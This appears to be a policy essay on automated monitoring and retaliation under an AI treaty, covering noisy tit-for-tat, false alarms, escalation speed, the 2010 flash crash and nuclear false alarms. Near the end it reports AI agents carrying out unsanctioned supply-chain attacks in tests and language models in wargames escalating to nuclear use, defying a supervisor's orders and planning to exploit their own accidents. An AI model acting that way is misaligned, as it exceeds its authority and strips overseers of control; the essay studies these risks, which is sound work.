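| 3 | Breaches, in answer to round 2 | Complies, because A complied in round 2 | 5 | 0 |
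| 4 | Complies, because B complied in round 3 | Breaches, in answer to round 3 | 0 | 5 |

The exchange continues this way until another error occurs. Each state averages 2.5, and in each state's record, all of its own breaches are responses to breaches by the other side.

A second error can end the exchange or make it worse. If A's system overlooks one of B's breaches, both states comply in the next round. If B's system raises another false alarm while A is complying, both breach from the next round until another error occurs. In the long run, the two states spend a quarter of the rounds complying together, half taking turns to breach, and a quarter breaching together. Each complies half the time and averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. Two systems that tossed a coin in every round would do equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that this long-run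 average is the same for any error rate between zero and one half.

The error rate determines how fast compliance declines. If each system misreads 1 per cent of moves and a round lasts a month, the chance that a state complies in a given month is still about 89 per cent after one year and 65 per cent after five. Compliance with a treaty meant to last a year or two would therefore fall much less than it would in the long run.

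The grim trigger does worse because one detected breach ends cooperation for good. At the same error rate, the probability that a false alarm would have ended the treaty within five years is about 70 per cent. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, calls permanent retaliation highly susceptible to noise. Even in his second tournament, which had no noise, the grim trigger finished 52nd of 62 entries, because it never again cooperated with programs that had only been testing its reactions.

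### Forgiving one breach in three

Errors do less damage if each system leaves some apparent breaches unpunished. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse when there are errors, however rare, and that cooperating unconditionally some of the time can fix this without inviting exploitation.

Let c be the share of rounds in which a state complies. Suppose that errors make it breach after 1 per cent of the other's compliant moves, and that it forgives one breach in three. If both states behave this way, c settles where

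c = 0.99c + (1/3)(1 − c),

which gives c ≈ 0.97 and an average payoff of 2.97. A strict system complies after a breach only by mistake, so 0.01 takes the place of 1/3 and c falls to 0.5. Even forgiving one breach in ten would raise it to 0.91.

How much a state can forgive depends on what a cheat could gain. Suppose B forgives with probability q, and A breaches once and then goes back to complying. A gains 2 points from its breach. In the next round B imposes a sanction with probability 1 − q, and A then gets 0 instead of 3. A patient state gains nothing by this if

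3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q ≤ 1/3.

A could also breach in every round. It would then get 5 whenever B forgave it and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average, which is no more than 3 if q ≤ 1/2. Molander's formula takes the smaller of the two limits. With T = 5 for a lone breach, R = 3 for mutual compliance, P = 1 for mutual breach and S = 0 for complying alone, it reads

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

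(The Stanford Encyclopedia's article gives 25 per cent for these payoffs, which doesn't match its own formula.) The same limit applied to Oesterheld's simulating programs for the same reason.

B's system can forgive at most one third of breaches and still deter cheating, and only if the other state is very patient and never escapes detection. At δ = 0.9 the limit falls to about 26 per cent, because the sanction comes a round late and so weighs less. Missed breaches also lower the limit, since overlooking a breach has the same effect as forgiving it. If the system misses one breach in five, it can forgive only about 17 per cent of those it detects, even when the other state is very patient. If it misses more than a third, even a system that forgives nothing no longer deters cheating. States with poor monitors may therefore be the least able to forgive breaches, although they have the most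 need to.

Forgiveness also lowers B's score against a state that always breaches. B gets 1 point a round if it is strict and 0.67 if it forgives one breach in three, while the cheating state gets 2.33 instead of 1. That is still less than the 2.97 the cheating state would get by complying, but more than each of two honest states with strict systems gets in the long run.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of such rules in 1992, letting the successful ones multiply. Most runs ended in constant breach. If the initial population included something close to tit-for-tat, cooperation recovered, but the strict rule then gave way to one that forgave about a third of breaches. Grim repeated the simulation with 121 rules and some chance of error in every move. Tit-for-tat had driven out the constant breachers by the 250th generation, and was then replaced by rules that forgave about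 10, then 20 and finally 30 per cent of breaches. When he placed the players on a grid where each met only its neighbours, still more generous rules did best, forgiving about two thirds. The simulations suggest that strictness helps to establish cooperation and generosity helps to sustain it, although states can't count on a population of rivals that evolves in their favour.

A state could also forgive on a schedule instead of at random, for example by retaliating only after two breaches in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, reviewing earlier work, describes this rule as much more forgiving than tit-for-tat but still resistant to exploitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule finished ahead of tit-for-tat, which came sixth of 21, in a tournament that altered 10 per cent of moves at random. But a retaliation pact works only if the parties know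 the rules, and once A has read B's code, A can breach in every second round, never trigger a sanction and average 4 points. If B forgives at random, A can never be sure that a breach will go unpunished, although B's government might find it hard to justify letting a random number decide whether to punish A.

### Admitting fault

The exchange can also stop if the state that began it accepts its punishment. *Contrite tit-for-tat* tracks whether each side is in good standing. A state loses good standing if it commits a breach against another state in good standing, and regains it by complying. A state that sanctions another in bad standing acts lawfully and does not lose standing for it.

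Suppose A's engineers start an undeclared run by accident, and both sides know it. A's system does not retaliate against B's sanction, because A was at fault. It accepts one round of penance, as in Farrell and Maskin's solution, and then both states comply again. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works very well against players that have not adapted to noise. If the others have adapted, contrition restores cooperation faster and doesn't expose a state to exploitation.

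Their errors were mistakes in carrying out a move, whereas a false alarm is a mistake in observing one. When B's system wrongly accuses A, B records A as in bad standing and sanctions it. A's record shows A in good standing, so A treats the sanction as a breach and retaliates. B then records that retaliation as a new breach against an innocent state. This restarts the cycle that ruined strict tit-for-tat. In *The logic of contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) found that contrite tit-for-tat corrects errors of execution well but is vulnerable to errors of perception. Contrition requires both states to have the same record of who is at fault, which they may not have if their systems judge separately.

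If B later discovers its mistake, it can make amends. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* found in simulations that forgiveness can survive under noise if the apology is sincere, and tested how this result changes with the amount the apologizer gives up. Under a treaty, B might pay compensation for an unjustified sanction. This would also discourage B from setting its threshold for action too low, but it would give B a reason not to look for its own mistakes.

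Under a rule known as *Pavlov*, or win-stay, lose-shift, states don't need to agree on who was at fault. Each system repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. After a false alarm, B breaches once, then both breach once, and then both comply again. But a state that always breaches against Pavlov alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as it would get by complying. Wu and Axelrod found that Pavlov was not robust.

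### Punishing when nobody has cheated

A pact can't forgive every doubtful violation, because its sanctions would then fail to deter any state that can keep the evidence doubtful. Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled this problem for cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The firms agree to restrict output but see only the market price, which drops if a rival secretly sells more and also if demand happens to be weak. Whenever the price falls below a set level, all the firms increase their output for a fixed time, which lowers their profits.

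If the arrangement works, no firm ever cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand, and every firm knows this. The firms must still go through with each price war, because a firm that expected the others to overlook a low price would start to cheat.

The treaty game shows how much states can lose this way. Suppose A and B both rent data centres in a third country and can see only the centres' total power use. Their agreed alarm goes off in 10 per cent of the rounds in which both comply and in 60 per cent of those in which one breaches. After an alarm, both suspend the treaty for k rounds. A state gains 2 points by cheating. At δ = 0.9, its expected loss from suspension is 1.96 if k = 3, just too little to deter it, and 2.36 if k = 4, which is enough. With four-round suspensions neither state cheats, but false alarms keep the treaty suspended for about four rounds in every fourteen.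 Their average payoff, with later rounds discounted, is 2.53 instead of 3.

Real states would sometimes cheat, so some of the alarms would be correct, and the proportion would depend on how common cheating is. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of complying states each year. If one state in ten breaches the treaty in a given year, about 10 per cent of the monitor's alarms are false. If the treaty deters so well that only one state in a hundred breaches it, about 55 per cent are false. A reported 93 per cent probability of breach therefore has to reflect the actual rate of cheating, and it will be too high if developers trained the system on examples in which cheating was more common than it is among real states.

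Part of the loss in the power example occurs because nobody can tell which state caused the alarm, so both have to suffer. Separate meters would make it possible to fine one state and give the money to the other. A fine of 4 points for each alarm would deter a breach that gains 2 points and raises the chance of an alarm by one half. Two innocent states would on average pay each other equal amounts and keep their 3 points a round. A single enforcer with meters in every data centre could run this system more easily than rivals who watch from outside. But each state would then profit when the enforcer convicted the other, as with the deposits discussed above.

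### When a faster reaction is worse

In the basic theory, which assumes that the monitors are right, a shorter detection lag always strengthens a treaty. When evidence is noisy, reacting sooner also means acting on less of it.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Let p be the chance of an alarm in a round when both states comply, and let a breach multiply it by r. Each alarm costs a state some amount D. To deter a breach that gains 2, the extra chance of an alarm times D must be at least 2:

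(r − 1)pD ≥ 2.

A complying state suffers the same loss D with probability p in every round, which is an average loss of pD. This average is at least 2 / (r − 1), so the state can't average more than 3 − 2 / (r − 1). In the power example r is 6, and the ceiling is 2.6. The ceiling depends on how much more likely the alarm is when somebody has cheated, not on how patient the states are.

Suppose the readings vary randomly from day to day and a breach raises the monthly total by two standard deviations. Random highs and lows partly cancel over a month, so the same breach is harder to detect in a single day or hour. It raises one day's reading by only 0.37 standard deviations and one hour's by 0.07. The table assumes normally distributed noise, a discount factor of 0.9 per month, the best possible alarm threshold and no punishment harsher than permanent mutual breach.

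| How often both states read the meter and react | Highest average payoff |
|---|---|
| Every month | 2.99 |
| Every week | 2.84 |
| Every day | 1.83 |
| Every hour | 1, the same as having no treaty |

Reacting once a month does almost no harm here, but the treaty collapses if states react every hour. Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce discovered this effect in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991). They showed that more patience helps cooperation, but letting partners act more often can hurt it, and delaying information can help. Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved an extreme version in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). In their model, two firms sell the same product and see a price that moves continuously with random noise. As the firms become able to respond faster and faster, they lose any gain from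 colluding.

The states can't solve the problem just by taking readings every hour and acting on them once a month. If the readings are low for the first three weeks, a state that sees them knows it can cheat in the fourth with little risk. If they are already high enough to trigger the alarm, it has nothing more to lose by cheating that month. The readings therefore have to stay secret until the month ends. An enforcer that owned the sensors could keep the readings sealed. Under a retaliation pact, each government could look at its own sensors at any time, and the others couldn't check whether it had waited.

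The result applies to evidence that builds up gradually, like power readings or heat in satellite images. Some evidence comes instead as a rare, distinct event, such as a defector with documents or a seized shipment of chips. A breach might make such an event ten times as likely in any given month, but also ten times as likely in any given hour, so r stays the same and a fast reaction does no harm. A pact could reasonably allow its systems to act at once on these events and require them to wait before acting on gradual evidence. Waiting is dangerous, though, if the breach might succeed before the month is over.

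### How an error reaches other states

An error between two states can also draw in a third, for example if C's system mistakes B's sanction for the first breach.

*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models this kind of spread. Each player in the model plays a separate repeated game with every neighbour, but sometimes responds to one neighbour as if it were another. If C breaches against B, B may then breach against A. Reiter and colleagues placed one player that always breached in the middle of 24 tit-for-tat players on a square grid, and in time all 24 were breaching too. When the 24 forgave one breach in three, only those close to the constant breacher lost much.

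Confusion did more harm when players had more connections. With 16 players arranged in a circle, forgiving players did better than a constant breacher as long as they confused their neighbours no more than 85 per cent of the time. When everyone played with everyone, the limit was 41 per cent. A treaty in which every party watches every other has this denser structure. Dense networks also limited how generous players could be, because forgiving the breacher raised its payoff.

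A single mistake did less damage than a player that always breached. Forgiving players recovered fully from the mistake, and did so faster when they mixed up their neighbours more often. Reiter and colleagues had human confusion and mood in mind, and AI systems need not confuse one state with another. But C might lower its trust in B after seeing B break off declarations, which would have much the same effect. C's system could avoid this only if it recognised B's action as a sanction and accepted B's reason for it.

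Acemoglu and Wolitzky remark that an enforcer makes accidental contagion much less likely. When a group relies on its members to withdraw cooperation, one member's slip is enough to start a general breakdown. They mention an account of Somalia in which small offences set off feuds and even wars between clans. With an enforcer, a breakdown occurs only if a member slips and the enforcer then fails to punish it. If each error happened independently in 1 per cent of rounds, each member would set off a breakdown in one round in 100 without an enforcer and one in 10,000 with one.

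That comparison is about real slips by members. If an enforcer wrongly convicts a state that complied, the state suffers one unjust punishment and cooperation continues, provided the other states trust the ruling and the convicted state accepts it. A great power that knew it was innocent might well refuse. The comparison also requires the member's error and the enforcer's error to be independent, which they would not be if one faulty meter both caused A to exceed its limit and hid the excess from the enforcer.

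### Twenty monitors or one

Suppose five states have signed the treaty. Under a retaliation pact, each watches the other four, which makes 20 separate judgements. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

An enforcer makes only five judgements, one for each state. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being a false accusation, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent. The enforcer could also set up three independent panels, each with the same error rate, and convict only if at least two agree. The chance of wrongly convicting a given state would then be 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent, and the chance of wrongly convicting at least one of the five would be about 0.15 per cent.

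The table's last column gives the chance that an arrangement detects a given breach, assuming each monitor or panel catches 80 per cent of breaches.

| Arrangement for five states | False alarm within a year | False alarm within ten years | Breach detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pact, each of 20 monitors acting alone | 18% | 87% | 99.8% |
| Pact, two of a state's four watchers must agree | 0.3% | 2.9% | 97% |
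| Enforcer with one panel | 4.9% | 39% | 80% |
| Enforcer with three panels, two must agree | 0.15% | 1.5% | 90% |

The pact that requires no agreement between monitors is the most likely to catch a cheat, but also the most likely to punish an innocent state. The second row shows that these false alarms come from letting each monitor act alone. B could agree to sanction A only when C, D or E had also found a breach. This would remove nearly all the false alarms, and the pact would still be more likely to detect a breach than the three panels. However, the monitors would have to share their findings, and perhaps the intelligence behind them, and C might withhold a finding against a friendly state.

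These percentages measure how often an error occurs, not how many states act on it. Under the pact, which has 20 separate monitors, one state wrongly sanctions another about once every five years. The enforcer's single panel makes a false ruling only once every 20 years, but all four other states then act on it, so the average is also one mistaken sanction every five years. The enforcer's mistaken sanctions all fall on one state at once, while the pact's come one at a time and each may start a cycle of retaliation.

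Requiring agreement does not always help. The three panels catch 90 per cent of breaches because each catches well over half on its own. If each caught only 40 per cent, at least two would agree on just 35 per cent of breaches. Voting helps least with rare or well-hidden violations, which may be the most dangerous.

### Errors that all the monitors share

All of this arithmetic assumes that the monitors err independently, but three panels that run on one AI model or read the same meters may make the same mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues recognised this problem for votes among copies of an AI. Correlated errors can easily dominate the result.

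Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that a software update makes every panel classify routine maintenance as a hidden training run. The yearly chance of a false conviction then rises from 0.15 to about 0.65 per cent, with more than three quarters of it due to the common fault. Using nine panels instead of three would practically eliminate the independent errors but would not reduce the 0.5 per cent chance of the common fault.

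A common fault can also cause false alarms against every party at once. If all five states do routine maintenance, the enforcer condemns all five. The chance of three panels wrongly convicting every party in one year is one in 200 with the fault, but would be negligible without it. An enforcer that held digital keys to every party's chips might then shut down all their data centres at once.

If the members of a retaliation pact buy monitoring software from one supplier, all 20 monitors can also raise the same false alarm at once, and each state then finds that every other state has cheated. Two strict tit-for-tat systems that make this mistake at the same moment both breach in the next round and stay in mutual breach until another error occurs, which takes about 50 rounds at a 1 per cent error rate. Systems that forgive one breach in three are back to about 85 per cent compliance after five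 rounds.

Using different models, sensors and development teams makes a common fault less likely. A pact has some advantage here, because rival states will probably build their own systems anyway, while an enforcer has to pay for variety deliberately. Neither can be sure of avoiding a common fault, because separate teams may train their models on similar data, and an incorrect chip register would mislead them all. Simultaneous findings against every party would at least be a recognisable warning of such a fault. An enforcer sees all of its own findings, so it could hold back every sanction until people had checked the equipment. The members of a pact could do the same only if they pooled their findings.

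### How reliable verification of an AI agreement would be

The 1 per cent in these examples is an assumption. There is no known measured rate of false alarms for any system that monitors AI training between rival states. Recent work deals mainly with what such a system would have to measure and the obstacles it would face.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of computation. He considers large runs reasonably visible because they need many chips and a lot of power, but he shares Vaynman and Volpe's concern that civilian and military work may be hard to tell apart. He says the parties would have to settle how large an undeclared run the system must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly, and how to count a run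 spread over several sites. He argues that instruments have measurable error rates but that governments decide how much error to accept.

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from the science, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

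More access would reduce errors but also reveal secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on new technology in arms control, argues that states may refuse a treaty because its verification is too useful for spying. AI makes this worse in one respect, since a system that can find a hidden run in chip records can also infer from them how a laboratory works. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads states to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access. A more accurate monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. He hopes for methods that reveal only whether a state complied. Researchers have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he says it is conjecture that this would work against a state trying to defeat it.

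Nuclear arms control has a longer record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear non-proliferation agreements, American-Russian limits, and test bans. Earlier and weaker systems did fail, as when international inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI training through its chips could become manageable, but only after substantial preparation, including secure ways to inspect the chips.

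This record is weaker evidence than it seems. The strong systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and a system that missed one breach in five would still catch three out of three about half the time. The record also covers only missed breaches, so it gives no rate of false alarms. In those systems, people reviewed the evidence and governments argued about it before acting, so they had time to notice a mistaken reading. A treaty that lets machines impose sanctions would lose some of that protection.

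Daley recommends that governments, laboratories and chip makers jointly test what candidate systems detect and what they leak before anyone negotiates a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, which he thinks is far too slow for AI. The comparison of the two designs depends heavily on the error rates such tests would measure. If the true error rate were 5 per cent instead of 1, five states with separate monitors would face a 64 per cent chance of a false alarm each year. A single panel would face 23 per cent, and three independent panels 3.6 per cent.

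## Escalation at machine speed

### Response ratios

The rate of false alarms determines how often states impose sanctions by mistake, but not how large those sanctions become. In the treaty game every breach is the same size, so two systems locked in retaliation can at worst hold each other to 1 point a round. Real sanctions can grow from one response to the next, depending on the *response ratio*, which is the size of a response divided by the harm that provoked it.

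Suppose B sanctions A by mistake, A retaliates, B retaliates in turn, and so on, with each sanction 1.2 times as large as the one before. After ten responses, the sanction is about six times as large as the first, since 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2. If each sanction is instead 0.8 times as large as the one before, the tenth response is about a tenth the size of the first sanction, and the sanctions never total more than five times the first.

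Retaliation can escalate without either state intending it. If each system inflicts exactly the harm it records, but overestimates its own state's losses by 20 per cent, each retaliation will be 1.2 times as large as the last. People make a similar error. In an experiment that Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues published in 2003, pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's fingers, with instructions to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by about 38 per cent a turn. Shergill and colleagues attributed this to the way the brain discounts pressure that people exert themselves. A machine need not share that trait, but a state's system can count its own side's losses in full while detecting only part of the other side's, which could bias it in the same direction.

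When the two states have different ratios, the product of the ratios determines whether sanctions escalate. If A responds at 1.5 and B at 0.6, each full cycle multiplies the sanction by 0.9 and the exchange fades. B can therefore stop a spiral by itself, but only by responding more weakly, which deters breaches less. In the treaty game, A gains 2 points from a lone breach and B loses 3, so B's response must be at least two thirds of the harm to deter A. If the response comes one round late and δ is 0.9, the minimum rises to 0.74. If B also misses one breach in five, it rises to 0.93.

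Two equally strict states would then have to keep their response ratios between 0.93 and 1. A state that can't measure its losses to within a few per cent can't be sure of staying in that range. If A retaliates at a ratio of 1.5, B has to stay below 0.67 for the exchange to fade, which is too low to deter A. No response ratio below 1 can deter a breach that benefits A more than it harms B.

The states could escape this conflict by retaliating at full strength against breaches and never against lawful sanctions, as a penal code requires. This rule fails after a false alarm, because the two states' records disagree about who is at fault. Low retaliation ratios matter most in these disputed cases.

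### Seconds instead of days

States that expel each other's diplomats may take days over each response. Two automated systems could revoke digital keys or break into each other's networks within seconds. The table shows how long a sanction would take to grow a hundredfold.

| Response ratio | Responses needed | One response every three days | One response every five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 95 | 285 days | 8 minutes |
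| 1.2 | 26 | 78 days | 2 minutes |
| 1.5 | 12 | 36 days | 1 minute |

Speed does no such damage when the ratio is below 1. At a ratio of 0.8, the sanction falls to a hundredth of its original size after 21 responses, which take less than two minutes at the faster pace.

Suppose an official needs ten minutes to notice an exchange, understand it and switch B's system off. At the slower pace, nothing changes in that time. At the faster one, the systems can make 120 responses, and at a ratio of 1.2 the formula gives a sanction about three billion times as large as the first. No state could impose that, and long before then each system would have used every means of retaliation its government had connected to it. The damage would therefore depend on what those means were. Cyberattacks could follow one another this quickly, but embargoes on chip shipments could not.

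### The flash crash of 2010

In a well-documented case from financial markets, programs reacted to each other faster than people could follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with share prices already falling, a trading program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that it sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for nine minutes and then began selling them on. Their sales raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

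Few other buyers were left, and the high-frequency programs traded mostly with each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that the price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The contract had just reached its lowest price of the day, and its recovery began with the pause. Regulators also described a separate collapse in individual shares, which the pause did not prevent.

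The selling program responded to a quantity that its own sales helped increase. A retaliation system would have the same flaw if it counted all hostile activity by A as evidence of a breach, because B's own sanctions would provoke some of that activity.

Regulators responded by also requiring exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed to replace this rule with "limit up-limit down", according to the Federal Register's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). The newer mechanism is closer to a cap than to the delay imposed by the older rule. An impact assessment for the UK government explains that it lets trading continue, but only within upper and lower price limits.

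Regulators found it hard to decide what should trigger a trading halt and how long it should last. Market-wide halts had existed since 1988, but the fall in 2010 was too small to trigger them. Regulators later lowered the first threshold from 10 per cent to 7, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. An earlier revision had raised it because of concern that hasty halts might set off panic selling, as the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* explained. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported.

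The new thresholds triggered trading halts in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group reviewed the halts and concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The evidence for halts is encouraging but not conclusive, because nobody could compare that market with an identical one that had kept trading.

A financial exchange can halt all trading at once. A single treaty enforcer can similarly suspend all its sanctions at once, but a retaliation pact has no equivalent way to halt every member's retaliation.

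### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard.

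On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radar later detected no missiles. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

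The officers in 1979 compared the alarm with independent sensors, which a well-designed machine could also do. Petrov had to decide before other evidence came in, so he relied on his judgement of what a real attack would look like. A machine could have applied that test only if its designers had thought of it in advance. Both cases also depended on people having a few minutes to question the alarm. At one response every five seconds, the systems would have exchanged dozens of sanctions in that time.

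These cases can't show how reliable people are, because if an officer had passed on a false alarm and a war had followed, few people might be left to study it. The officers also had an easier task than officials under a treaty might have. They had to decide whether missiles were on their way, which would soon become obvious, whereas doubts about an undeclared training run could last for months.

### Wargames and simulated crises

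*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, draws on a wargame of a conventional conflict in which the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their machines had. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation. A retaliation system could therefore miss a state's attempt to end an exchange. The study was exploratory, and a single game can reveal a danger but not how likely it is.

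Researchers have since let language models make the decisions, and Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise the early work in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, make decisions for simulated nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 somewhat newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

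#### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

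At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 per cent of actual tactical uses. The models sometimes reduced their violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The simulation also included accidents. With a small probability, it replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had chosen it. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the rival would now think them reckless. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and an accident turned it into all-out war. Accidents did the most damage when the model's chosen action was already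 close to that level.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. A treaty on AI could easily create deadlines, since B may have only weeks left to stop A's secret project.

The design probably encouraged escalation. The models played leaders with assigned personalities, including one who liked taking risks, and could win by gaining territory. They faced no real consequences. The 21 games are also too few to estimate rates precisely.

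#### A test with 380,000 answers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower question with far more data. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM.

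The gap between under 2 per cent of answers and 95 per cent of games is smaller than it looks. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap may come from the different models and scenarios, or from the presence of an opponent. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, so no model had to respond to a rival's last move. Their results are evidence of how often a system would start something dangerous, while Payne's show how an exchange develops afterwards.

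The models in the larger test were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

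A pact depends on states knowing what sanction will follow a breach, so models like these should not choose the sanction. A fixed schedule could set it instead, and a model could at most help judge whether a breach had occurred.

### Agents that exceed their authority

A written limit restrains an AI system only if the system obeys it. In 2026, developers and government testers reported several cases of AI agents acting outside their authorised scope. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. After an incident in its own tests in July, the institute warned that capable agents with privileged access may cause harm through unintended actions, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute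 flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

Behaviour in tests doesn't give an error rate for a treaty system, but either design would need an agent with this kind of access. If B's government wants its system only to suspend declarations, an instruction not to attack A's network is a weak safeguard. Giving the system no tools or passwords for an attack would be safer. A would also struggle to tell whether an agent had exceeded its orders or followed them. According to a paper published by The Forge, an Australian defence site, mistaking errors for deliberate attacks is one of three ways automation drives escalation. The other two are faster warfare and the boldness of leaders who risk fewer of their own people.

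### When a major power resists the enforcer

A single enforcer avoids the exchange of sanctions between rivals, because B and C don't punish A themselves. But the enforcer could end up in a confrontation with the state it punishes. Suppose it withdraws the digital keys that A's chips need. A might expel the inspectors, disconnect the meters and attack the enforcer's computers. If the treaty treats each of these acts as a new breach, the enforcer's schedule requires heavier sanctions, which give A more reason to attack. This continues until A gives in or the enforcer runs out of sanctions.

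Past institutions had little power to enforce their decisions, so states could defy them without destroying them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 1993 North Korea refused special inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An enforcer that could switch off a country's data centres would be much harder to ignore, and that country might conclude that it had to submit or fight.

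A state that expects to do worse under the enforcer also has a motive to attack before the enforcer is ready. Suppose A expects 3 points a round without the enforcer and 2 with it, perhaps because it fears biased rulings. At δ = 0.9, the difference has a present value of 10 points. If A loses 4 points by attacking and a failed attack changes nothing else, A gains on average by attacking when its chance of success is above 0.4. That chance might be 0.6 while engineers are still installing the enforcer's meters and keys, but 0.2 once the enforcer has backup sites everywhere, so A would gain only by attacking early.

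Theorists of international relations call this a preventive motive. Israel acted on one in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi reactor before the reactor began operating, although its target was a suspected weapons programme, not an enforcer. In Payne's scenarios about rising and declining powers, models produced arguments in every game for acting before an opportunity closed. But their instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so this is weak evidence of what they would do without that warning.

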